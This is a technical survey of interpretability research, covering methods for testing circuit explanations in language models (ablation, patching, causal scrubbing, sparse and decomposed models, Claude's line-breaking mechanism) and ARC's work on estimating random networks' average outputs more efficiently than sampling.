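Each AlgZoo network does only one thing, so all of its weights are relevant to the task and any sequence of numbers is a valid test input. A researcher who wants to explain how a language model closes quotation marks has neither advantage. The model learned this from text along with everything else it does, and the same weights serve many purposes. The relevant inputs are also hard to define. An apostrophe can look like a closing quotation mark, a quotation can run over several paragraphs, and a line of code can contain quotation marks that don't close a quotation.

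An explanation of one capability can leave most of the model unexplained, but it has to show that the unexplained part doesn't interfere with that capability. This makes it a natural next step after AlgZoo. It doesn't require a proven bound, but a bound or a mechanistic estimate for a text model would need an explanation at least this good.

### Choosing a capability and its inputs

Researchers have mostly chosen capabilities that a simple rule can describe.

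| Capability | What the model has to work out | Where the boundary blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation mark | Which mark opened the quotation, and whether it has ended | Apostrophes, quotations inside quotations |
| Matching brackets | Which brackets are still open | Emoticons, stray brackets in comments |
| Choosing a pronoun | Whom the sentence is about, and whether a pronoun comes next | Names that both men and women have |
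| Breaking a line | How much room is left, and how long the next word is | Irregular margins, punctuation |

Researchers usually avoid the blurred cases by writing prompts from templates and comparing the model's scores for two possible answers. This makes scoring easy, but it can leave out half of the capability. For example, a model that only has to choose between a single and a double closing mark never has to decide when the quotation ends.

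Researchers can study an ordinary model, or train one that is easier to explain and then argue that the explanation carries over to ordinary models.

### Removing and replacing parts of a network

Most tests of an explanation change activations inside the model and measure the effect on its output. Suppose a neuron has the value 9 inside double quotation marks and 5 inside single ones.

Ablation removes the information that the neuron carries. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, a value it never normally takes, so the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to quotation marks. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average over a reference set of text, so the result depends on that set. If both marks are equally common in the set, the average is 7, which is within the neuron's normal range but doesn't show which mark is open. If the set contained only double quotation marks, the average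 would be 9, and the ablation would change nothing on a prompt with a double mark.

Activation patching copies a value from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs a sentence that opens a quotation with a single quotation mark, stores the neuron's activation of 5, and inserts it while the model processes the same sentence with a double quotation mark. If the model then closes the quotation with a single mark, the neuron carries the relevant information. But patching misses anything that is the same in both runs. For example, another part of the network may detect that a quotation is open, and swapping its activations has no effect because it is equally active in both sentences.

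Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter method, which the AI safety nonprofit developed to test a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis specifies which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. In this example it might claim that the neuron represents only the type of mark, and that everything outside a small circuit is irrelevant. The test then has five steps:

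1. Choose a prompt, for instance one with an open double mark.
2. Replace the neuron's value with its value on another random prompt that also has an open double mark.
3. Replace the activations outside the circuit with their values on unrelated prompts.
4. Run the rest of the network and record how well it predicts the closing mark.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and compare the average with the original model's.

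If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or leaves something out. For example, the neuron might also carry information about how long ago the quotation began. Redwood Research used the method to refine its explanation of how a small language model performs induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It also tested an explanation of a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

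A good score means little unless we also measure how specific the hypothesis is. The hypothesis that every detail of the network matters always passes, because it leaves nothing to replace.

### Standards for a complete explanation

The 2024 survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* found that most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had proposed three general criteria for a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average score on the task. F(C) is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of parts K.

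| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) |
| Completeness | F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K of parts in the circuit |
| Minimality | For every part v there is some set K such that removing v from C∖K changes the score substantially |

Completeness reveals when a circuit omits backup mechanisms. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still performs the task using the other copy. Minimality also allows for backups, since each copy looks unnecessary until the other is removed.

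All three criteria use average scores, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A complete explanation should therefore also predict what the model will do on unusual inputs before anyone runs them. It should also account for the remaining error by giving a figure for how much the unexplained parts contribute and a reason to expect the same on new inputs. Proof-grade interpretability depends on this last standard. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of explanations as faithful simplifications of a network.

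### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied their criteria to GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 prompts like this, generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), or odds of 35 to 1.

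They worked backward from the output with path patching, a form of patching that changes a component's effect only along chosen routes. This led them to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others pass on where it appeared, which makes a third group, the "name movers", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

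With the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the lead. This figure depends on what the researchers ablated and how. They replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Those sentences also call for a name at the end, so the ablation preserved whatever makes the model predict a name at all. The researchers also left every MLP running. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and the explanation doesn't cover what they do.

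The completeness tests showed larger gaps. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, and it then behaved much like the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups from both. But they also searched for sets that would make the two disagree, choosing heads one at a time, and found some whose removal made the leads differ by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original lead.

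A simpler circuit with about half as many heads as the full circuit came within 0.1 of the model's lead, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. But the simpler circuit was easier to prove incomplete, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse explanation.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it prefer the wrong one more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which it did so from 0.7% to 23%, while mentioning John again lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

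*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied formal tests to six published circuits and found that two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect, so those two were far from minimal. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets only 79.7% of indirect-object prompts right, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The two figures probably measure different things. Wang and colleagues tested which of two names the model prefers. The average probability it gave the right name was only 49%, so an explanation of the preference doesn't cover the other half of the probability.

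The circuit is now too well known to be used to test whether an AI system can find explanations by itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. A fair test needs a capability whose circuit no one has published.

### Training a model to be easier to explain

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had so few connections that the network couldn't easily spread one concept over many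 neurons.

The models learned from Python code generated by GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' ablation because it also removes the information that the prompt belongs to the task.

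The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit from the model badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers examined three of them by hand, spending about a day on each.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. An MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

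This explanation is nearly complete, but it treats the head's query, which determines what the head attends to, as constant. Fixing the query raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the approximation leaves about 18% of the query's contribution unexplained. The explanation also covers only which mark closes the string, not when the model closes it.

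The bracket circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two. In its simplest form it has seven nodes and four edges. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. A second head applies a threshold, and if the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

The explanation predicts two mistakes, because an average depends on the amount of text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the same list has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should predict only one. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, with the model predicting two closing brackets instead of one. Gao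 and colleagues confirmed both predictions and found that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists.

The explanation predicted errors on a kind of input that the researchers had not used to find it, which is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size. The circuit is small partly because the researchers manually removed components that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217.

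The circuits also do not fully pass causal scrubbing. The exact values of some nodes carry information that the descriptions leave out. In early experiments, the researchers also found it much harder to replace supposedly irrelevant activations with real values from other text than with averages. Activation patching gave good scores more easily, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. In a task about a variable's type, for example, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

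The main objection is that nobody uses sparse models. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one. This is not true of dense models, so the explanations may depend on training the model to be sparse.

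Gao and colleagues tried to connect dense and sparse models with "bridges", simple maps that translate one model's activations into the other's and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind of quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons worked less well. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't explain how the dense model processes it.

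### Taking an ordinary model's weights apart

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It was trained in the usual way on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The team, led mostly by Goodfire researchers, split each of the model's main weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and writes one pattern to the output.

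A matrix can be split into a sum in many ways, just as 7 is 3 + 4 but also 5 + 2. The method looks for a split in which each token needs only a few pieces and the others can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. An optimizer searches for the combinations that change the model's output most, and training adjusts the split so that even these have little effect. Without this requirement, a split could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly by using a separate piece for every training example, but it wouldn't explain how the model produces them.

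The resulting split has about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needs 205. The researchers measured how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. They express the results as "pretraining compute recovered". A score of 27%, for instance, means the altered model predicts text only as well as the original did 27% of the way through training. The last column below compares the same losses with uniform guessing over the vocabulary, which would give a loss of 10.83 nats.

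| Pieces switched on | Loss (nats per token) | Pretraining compute recovered | Improvement over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% | 99.9% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% | 98.4% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% | 97.2% |

The needed pieces thus explain either 12% or 97% of the model's performance, depending on the measure. The higher figure makes the explanation look more complete than it is, because a model gains most of its advantage over guessing early in training, from simple facts such as which words are common. An explanation could miss everything the model learned later and still score above 90%.

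Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found six pieces of the model that by themselves raise this to 0.895. The six form two readable pathways, one that carries the princess's gender forward and one that responds to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess".

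But when an optimizer switched parts of the other pieces back on in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the computation that suppresses other words. A second search required the circuit to withstand such attacks and kept 150 pieces. Under attack, this circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.443, well below the model's 0.586. The researchers did not try to understand the whole 150-piece circuit.

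They obtained similar results for "< u , v", which the model completes with a closing angle bracket. A circuit of 14 pieces looked convincing but failed under attack, and the more robust circuit had 158. Removing one layer's attention pieces from the full model cut the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the larger circuit, with everything outside the circuit switched off, left the probability near 1, so the circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition.

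These tests are a small-scale version of the disagreement between proofs and mechanistic estimates. The 150-piece circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.999 when the other pieces are switched on by random amounts, but only 0.443 under attack, and a stronger attack might lower the second figure further. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit random noise in pieces that the model isn't using, so requiring complete robustness could mean rejecting a good explanation. They don't know how much robustness to require.

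These circuits do not yet provide a proof or an estimate. The diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but no one can calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

The researchers also edited the model using a piece that is active at the start of emoticons. They redirected its output toward the letter "o", which made the model favor surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The researchers concede that they chose emoticons because the relevant pieces looked unusually tidy.

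In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai extended parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times as large. They narrow the possible ways to split the weights by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. They report recovering mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit, which is a promising sign that the method can scale. But recovering a familiar mechanism is a much easier test than explaining a capability completely.

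### How Claude decides where to break a line

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation of a capability in a commercial model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to count characters. If a 50-character line already has 42 characters, "river" fits, but the eight-letter "aluminum" doesn't because it also needs a space before it.

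Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku put line breaks in the right places with high probability. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a small model, but much smaller ones can do the same task.

They found that the model represents the character count as a position on a twisting curve. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two align when the count is a particular distance from the width. Several heads, each using a different distance, together give a fairly precise estimate of the room left on the line. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a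 simple boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers removed the dimensions that represent the count, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, this changed whether the model broke the line. They also built "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting by diverting particular attention heads.

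The 95% figure describes the average activations, not the share of line breaks that the explanation predicts. When the researchers trained classifiers to read the count from individual activations, the typical error was five characters, enough to affect many decisions near the margin. They did not determine how well the model infers the line width from earlier lines, which only narrow it to a range. They also mention many edge cases with punctuation, and say that the geometric analysis takes a lot of researcher time and is hard to apply to concepts less orderly than a count.

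Others have begun to check the result on open models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on models including Llama 3.1 8B. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks, and that automatically written descriptions of the relevant features are sometimes wrong. So Anthropic's explanation may not apply unchanged to a small model, even one that does the task well.

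### What should count as a pass

An explanation can look complete because researchers chose convenient prompts. If every test prompt contains one open quotation mark, the rules "copy the most recent opening mark" and "use whichever mark is more common so far" fit equally well, although they give different answers when one quotation contains another. Even with better prompts, different circuits or different splits of the weights may reproduce the same behavior, and some theorems address when this must happen. Researchers can try to tell rival explanations apart by looking for an intervention for which their predictions differ.

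The unexplained part is the harder problem because it may contain the causes of the model's rare errors. If a model closes 99% of quotations correctly, the rule "always close with the matching mark" predicts its behavior 99% of the time but doesn't predict any of its mistakes.

A fair test would use an ordinary model such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Once the method is final, an outsider would choose a capability whose circuit no one has published. The outsider would also write a rule for where the capability applies, then pick 10,000 such places at random from unseen text and write 1,000 unusual prompts. The explanation would pass if it met these conditions:

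- Under full causal scrubbing, the average loss on the task rises by at most 5% of what the model gains over the best simple rule.
- A search with a fixed compute budget finds no set of parts whose removal makes the circuit's score differ from the model's by more than 10% of the original score.
- On the unusual prompts, the explanation predicts the model's mistakes better than the simple rule does, without anyone running the model first.
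- Someone calculates the model's accuracy from the weights and the explanation, with a stated margin for the unexplained parts, and the measured accuracy falls within a margin of at most two percentage points.

Comparing the explanation with a simple rule instead of uniform guessing prevents the kind of inflation that raises a score from 12% to 97%. The last condition separates this test from most circuit research because it requires a number derived from the mechanism. A stricter judge could also use ARC's surprise accounting to penalize longer explanations.

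None of the explanations described here would pass. The string-closing circuit comes closest in detail, but it was found in a specially trained model and covers a choice between two tokens. The princess circuit comes from an ordinary model but covers a single prompt. The circuit for the matching sentence about a prince has 160 pieces, and only 95 of them appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. Explaining pronouns in general would therefore take many more pieces than explaining one sentence, unless researchers find a shorter description of what the pieces have in common.

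A pass might be about three times as likely in a world where proof-grade interpretability eventually works as in one where it doesn't, which would raise a 10% estimate of its eventual success to 25%. The factor shouldn't be much larger, because a pass could come from months of manual work on an unusually tidy capability. The same result on a weight-sparse model might justify a factor of 1.5, raising the estimate from 10% to 14%, since dense models could still be too hard to explain. If several teams met the first condition but never the last, that would count against both proofs and mechanistic estimates, because the teams would have understood the main mechanism without being able to quantify the rest.

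## Estimating a network's average output without running it

Nobody could use the explanations of language-model capabilities to calculate how often the model would be right. ARC's work on mechanistic estimates starts with such calculations. The simplest quantity to estimate is a network's average output over random inputs. Sampling already estimates this average well, so it is a clear standard for any other method to beat.

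### The matching sampling principle

Sampling needs about 1/ε² forward passes to estimate an average with a typical error of ε standard deviations, so an error of 1% of a standard deviation takes about 10,000 passes. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can be at least as accurate in about the same time.

ARC makes this precise for a network M with weights θ. An estimator G receives the weights, the advice π and the tolerance ε. For every possible choice of weights, some advice must exist that meets these conditions:

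- G takes time of order 1/ε² forward passes.
- The squared error of its estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- The advice is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor.

These conditions have a loophole, since the advice could simply contain the average output for G to copy. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context c and a random part x. The advice has to be the same for every context, and G must estimate the average over x for contexts chosen at random:

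E_c[ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x[M(c, x)] ].

A 20-bit context has about a million possible values. If the network has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, the advice can be roughly 32,000 bits long, which is far too short to store a million averages. So the advice has to contain information about the network that helps estimate all of them.

To illustrate why this might be possible, ARC describes a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs, which creates correlations that the advice can describe. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. Nothing explains that percentage, but if the advice includes the fact that the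 other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can ignore them and check the 1,024 settings.

If there is time to check only 512 settings, the estimator can assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because of cases like this, where much of the answer is due to chance. It expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

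The principle gives no method for finding the advice, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights, and a companion algorithm E turns the same seed into advice, taking at most a constant multiple of T's time. E can update the advice at each training step as the weights change. The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts. If building the advice took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

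The estimator has to use this advice without verifying it. Suppose T tries random networks until it finds one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E tracks the search, so its advice can include this fact, but not a short argument that would let the estimator confirm it. ARC calculates that verifying the advice would multiply the estimator's running time by the length of the weights, which is at least a billion for a model with a billion parameters. ARC therefore relies on E being accurate on average over training runs, so this version doesn't help with a model whose training nobody recorded.

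### From one neuron to a whole network

ARC's main method for random networks is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. The method passes a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer instead of actual inputs.

The simplest case is one ReLU neuron whose incoming value z follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Negative values become zero, so the neuron's average output is

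∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

In the first layer, neuron i receives a weighted sum of the inputs, z_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, z_i is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance σ_i² = Σ_j W_ij². The weights therefore determine the exact average output of every first-layer neuron.

A neuron in the second layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. The mean μ of this sum is the same weighted sum of their averages. Its variance also depends on the covariances between first-layer neurons, which are related because they read the same inputs. If the sum followed a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the neuron's average output would be

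μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left. Repeating these steps for each layer produces an estimate for the whole network. This version of the method is called covariance propagation.

The estimate is approximate because sums of ReLU outputs don't exactly follow a bell curve. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives the output of one first-layer neuron minus that of another, where the two are independent and σ = 1 for both. The difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.83, so the bell-curve formula gives an average output of 0.329. The exact answer is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The difference doesn't follow a bell curve because both first-layer neurons output zero at the same time in a quarter of cases, which creates a spike at zero.

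Cumulants measure such departures. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. For a bell curve, all cumulants of third order and above are zero. In the example, the third-order cumulant is also zero because the distribution is symmetric. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error. The rest comes from higher-order cumulants.

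The bell curve is a much better approximation in wide layers, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly bell-shaped. If the neuron combined 256 independent first-layer outputs, adding half and subtracting half, the bell-curve formula would be off by about 0.04%.

Tracking every cumulant is impossible. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order entries, 17 million third-order entries and more than four billion fourth-order ones, so cumulant propagation keeps cumulants only up to some order K. Multiplying by a weight matrix causes no new error, since each order can be updated separately and exactly. But a ReLU mixes the orders, so a fourth-order cumulant before it affects the mean after it. Dropping the fourth order makes that mean slightly wrong, and the error carries into the next layer.

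Some of the dropped terms are large even in wide networks. For two neurons whose incoming values Z_i and Z_j jointly follow a bell curve, the covariance after the activation function f is

Cov[f(Z_i), f(Z_j)] = Σ_k (1/k!) · a_k(i) · a_k(j) · Cov[Z_i, Z_j]^k,

where k runs from 1 upward and the coefficients a_k depend on f and on each neuron's mean and variance. In a layer of width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for 256 neurons. Its powers shrink quickly (1/16, 1/256, 1/4,096), so the first few terms are enough. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which is around 1, and the powers of 1 don't shrink.

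ARC's algorithm handles such repeated neurons separately. When K is odd, it also tracks a single number that summarizes the next order up. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

### What ARC proved and measured

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), ARC studies networks made up only of fully connected layers, each n neurons wide, with independent random weights of variance 2/n. ARC's algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output. ARC averages over many networks only when it scores the algorithm.

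The advantage over sampling is clearest for K = 2, where covariance propagation takes about as much computation as running n inputs. Its squared error is of order 1/n², which sampling would need about n² inputs to match. At width 256, ignoring constant factors, covariance propagation achieves the accuracy of 65,000 samples with the computation of 256. At third order and above, ARC stores the highest-order table in a compressed form that reduces the computation by a further factor of n.

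For a squared error of order ε², ARC's best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, but doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, though ARC believes that it could extend the proof.
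- The error is an average over random networks, so an individual network may do worse.

The theorem doesn't specify how wide a network must be before the advantage appears, so ARC tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256. It ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to find the true averages.

For networks with 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations. A standard improvement on random sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly, reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than ARC's methods did. ARC's methods have an even larger advantage when estimating the probability of rare outputs.

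The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks as the network gets deeper. It was around a thousandfold with 2 hidden layers and between tenfold and a hundredfold with 4. With 8, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. ARC conjectures that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At width 256, going from 4 layers to 32 raises L/n from 1/64 to 1/8, which makes the conjectured limit 512 times higher for K = 3.

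Counting operations also makes the method look faster than it currently is. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer than sampling on real hardware. Most of the running time goes to steps that account for few of the operations, and nobody has seriously optimized the code. The counts also leave out redundant operations in the current code that a better implementation could avoid. The slowness is a weakness in a practical tool, but it matters little to the scientific question because engineers can probably fix it.

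A more serious limitation is that random networks have learned nothing, so the advice in the matching sampling principle is empty. The result shows that an estimator can beat sampling when there is no learned mechanism to explain. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each step of training.

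ARC has also found mechanistic methods that are competitive with sampling on several other random problems. One problem is to estimate what share of a sphere lies on the chosen side of all k random planes through its center. ARC approximates the answer with a polynomial, adding one plane at a time and simplifying after each. Similar methods work for random logical formulas and for the permanents of random matrices (a permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs). ARC describes these methods as relatively general, but these problems involve no training either.

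### A first step toward trained networks

In 2025, ARC reported "substantial progress" on a network with one very wide hidden layer. Gradient descent trains only the second-layer weights, while the first-layer weights stay random.

Cumulant propagation isn't reliable for trained networks. With random second-layer weights, thousands of small contributions add up to roughly a bell curve. But training could put all the weight on two neurons that hold max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0). Their sum is |z|, which is never negative and whose distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. More generally, the method drops high-order cumulants, and training may make those the important ones.

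ARC instead uses a polynomial in the inputs to approximate the value just before the final activation function. The advice consists of tables of the polynomial's coefficients, one table for each degree. With 10 inputs, the table for degree 6 has a million entries. A network with a million hidden neurons has a million second-layer weights, so its advice has room for tables up to about degree 6. ARC believes it can build the tables alongside gradient descent.

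The unsolved part is estimating the average output from the tables. The cumulants of the polynomial are infinite sums of products of the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate these sums by brute force. Otherwise it has to identify which products are too small to matter, and ARC was still working on this when it described the project. ARC also warned that the finished algorithm might be so complex that it runs more slowly than sampling.

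This is more relevant to the overall plan than another improvement on random networks would be, because the advice now describes something the network has learned. But the problem is much easier when the first layer is random and fixed. When both layers learn, the network can change which input features it detects as well as how it combines them.

### A public contest on random networks

Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. When ARC announced the contest, it wrote that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

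AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its squared error by the share of the compute budget it used, or by one half if it used less than half. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table below shows each budget divided by the number of operations needed for one ordinary forward pass. The settings for the first two rounds come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

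| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget (operations) | Forward passes the budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | About 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | About 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² | About 65,000 |

Phase 1 went against ARC's expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". At the time, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks, and no official results seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Phase 2 is open until 17 October, and a participant says the winners will be announced on 15 November.

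*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the most detailed account of Phase 1 so far. jamesrahenry, a contestant, used a language model to help digest dozens of forum posts and technical reports. The census covers only methods that contestants chose to publish, and many of the strongest entries are missing. One contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

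The leading published entries improved on random sampling by choosing their inputs carefully. As in AlgZoo, the networks have no bias terms, so a formula can account for the length of the input vector and only its direction needs sampling. Several teams used the same set of about 66,000 evenly spread directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), one of these entries, reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling's. Part of that improvement is the bonus for using less compute, and the squared error was 2.7 times lower.

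The directions are the same for every network, but other improvements used the weights. Some programs found neurons that are almost always off or on and used less computation on them.

Cumulant propagation did much worse at this depth. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one participant found the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32, where the method was also unstable. The census doesn't specify whether the gain is over sampling or over a simpler version of the method. Successive doublings of depth multiplied the third-order method's error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, while ARC's conjectured limit would rise by a factor of 8 each time. The conjecture could still be true, since it gives only an upper limit, but the 11.8-fold increase leaves little reason to expect depth to matter less than ARC feared. The fourth-order method ran out of memory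 on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

Participants also found signs that the simpler versions are accurate partly by luck. Multiplying the second-order method's answers by 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third, which matched the accuracy of the full third-order method with one five-hundredth of the computation. Nobody has derived this constant from theory. In a separate test, when a participant replaced the variances in a tuned version with the true ones, the error became 8.5 times larger. The method's mistakes had been canceling each other, so correcting only some of them made the answer worse. An accurate final estimate is therefore weak evidence that the method describes each layer correctly.

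The best published method that avoids sampling compresses the fourth-order information into a few numbers per layer. On its own set of test networks, its error was 77% lower than the third-order method's and 48% lower than the full fourth-order method's, and it used roughly a two-hundredth of the fourth-order method's computation. Its error was still about eight times that of the best structured sampling.

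The same team got better results from mechanistic estimates by combining them with sampling. Suppose a mechanistic calculation puts a middle-layer neuron's average at 2.00, but the sampled inputs average 2.05. The sample is slightly high, so the program can adjust its final answer to compensate. Such corrections, based on estimates for the ninth layer, reduced the final error by about 18% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

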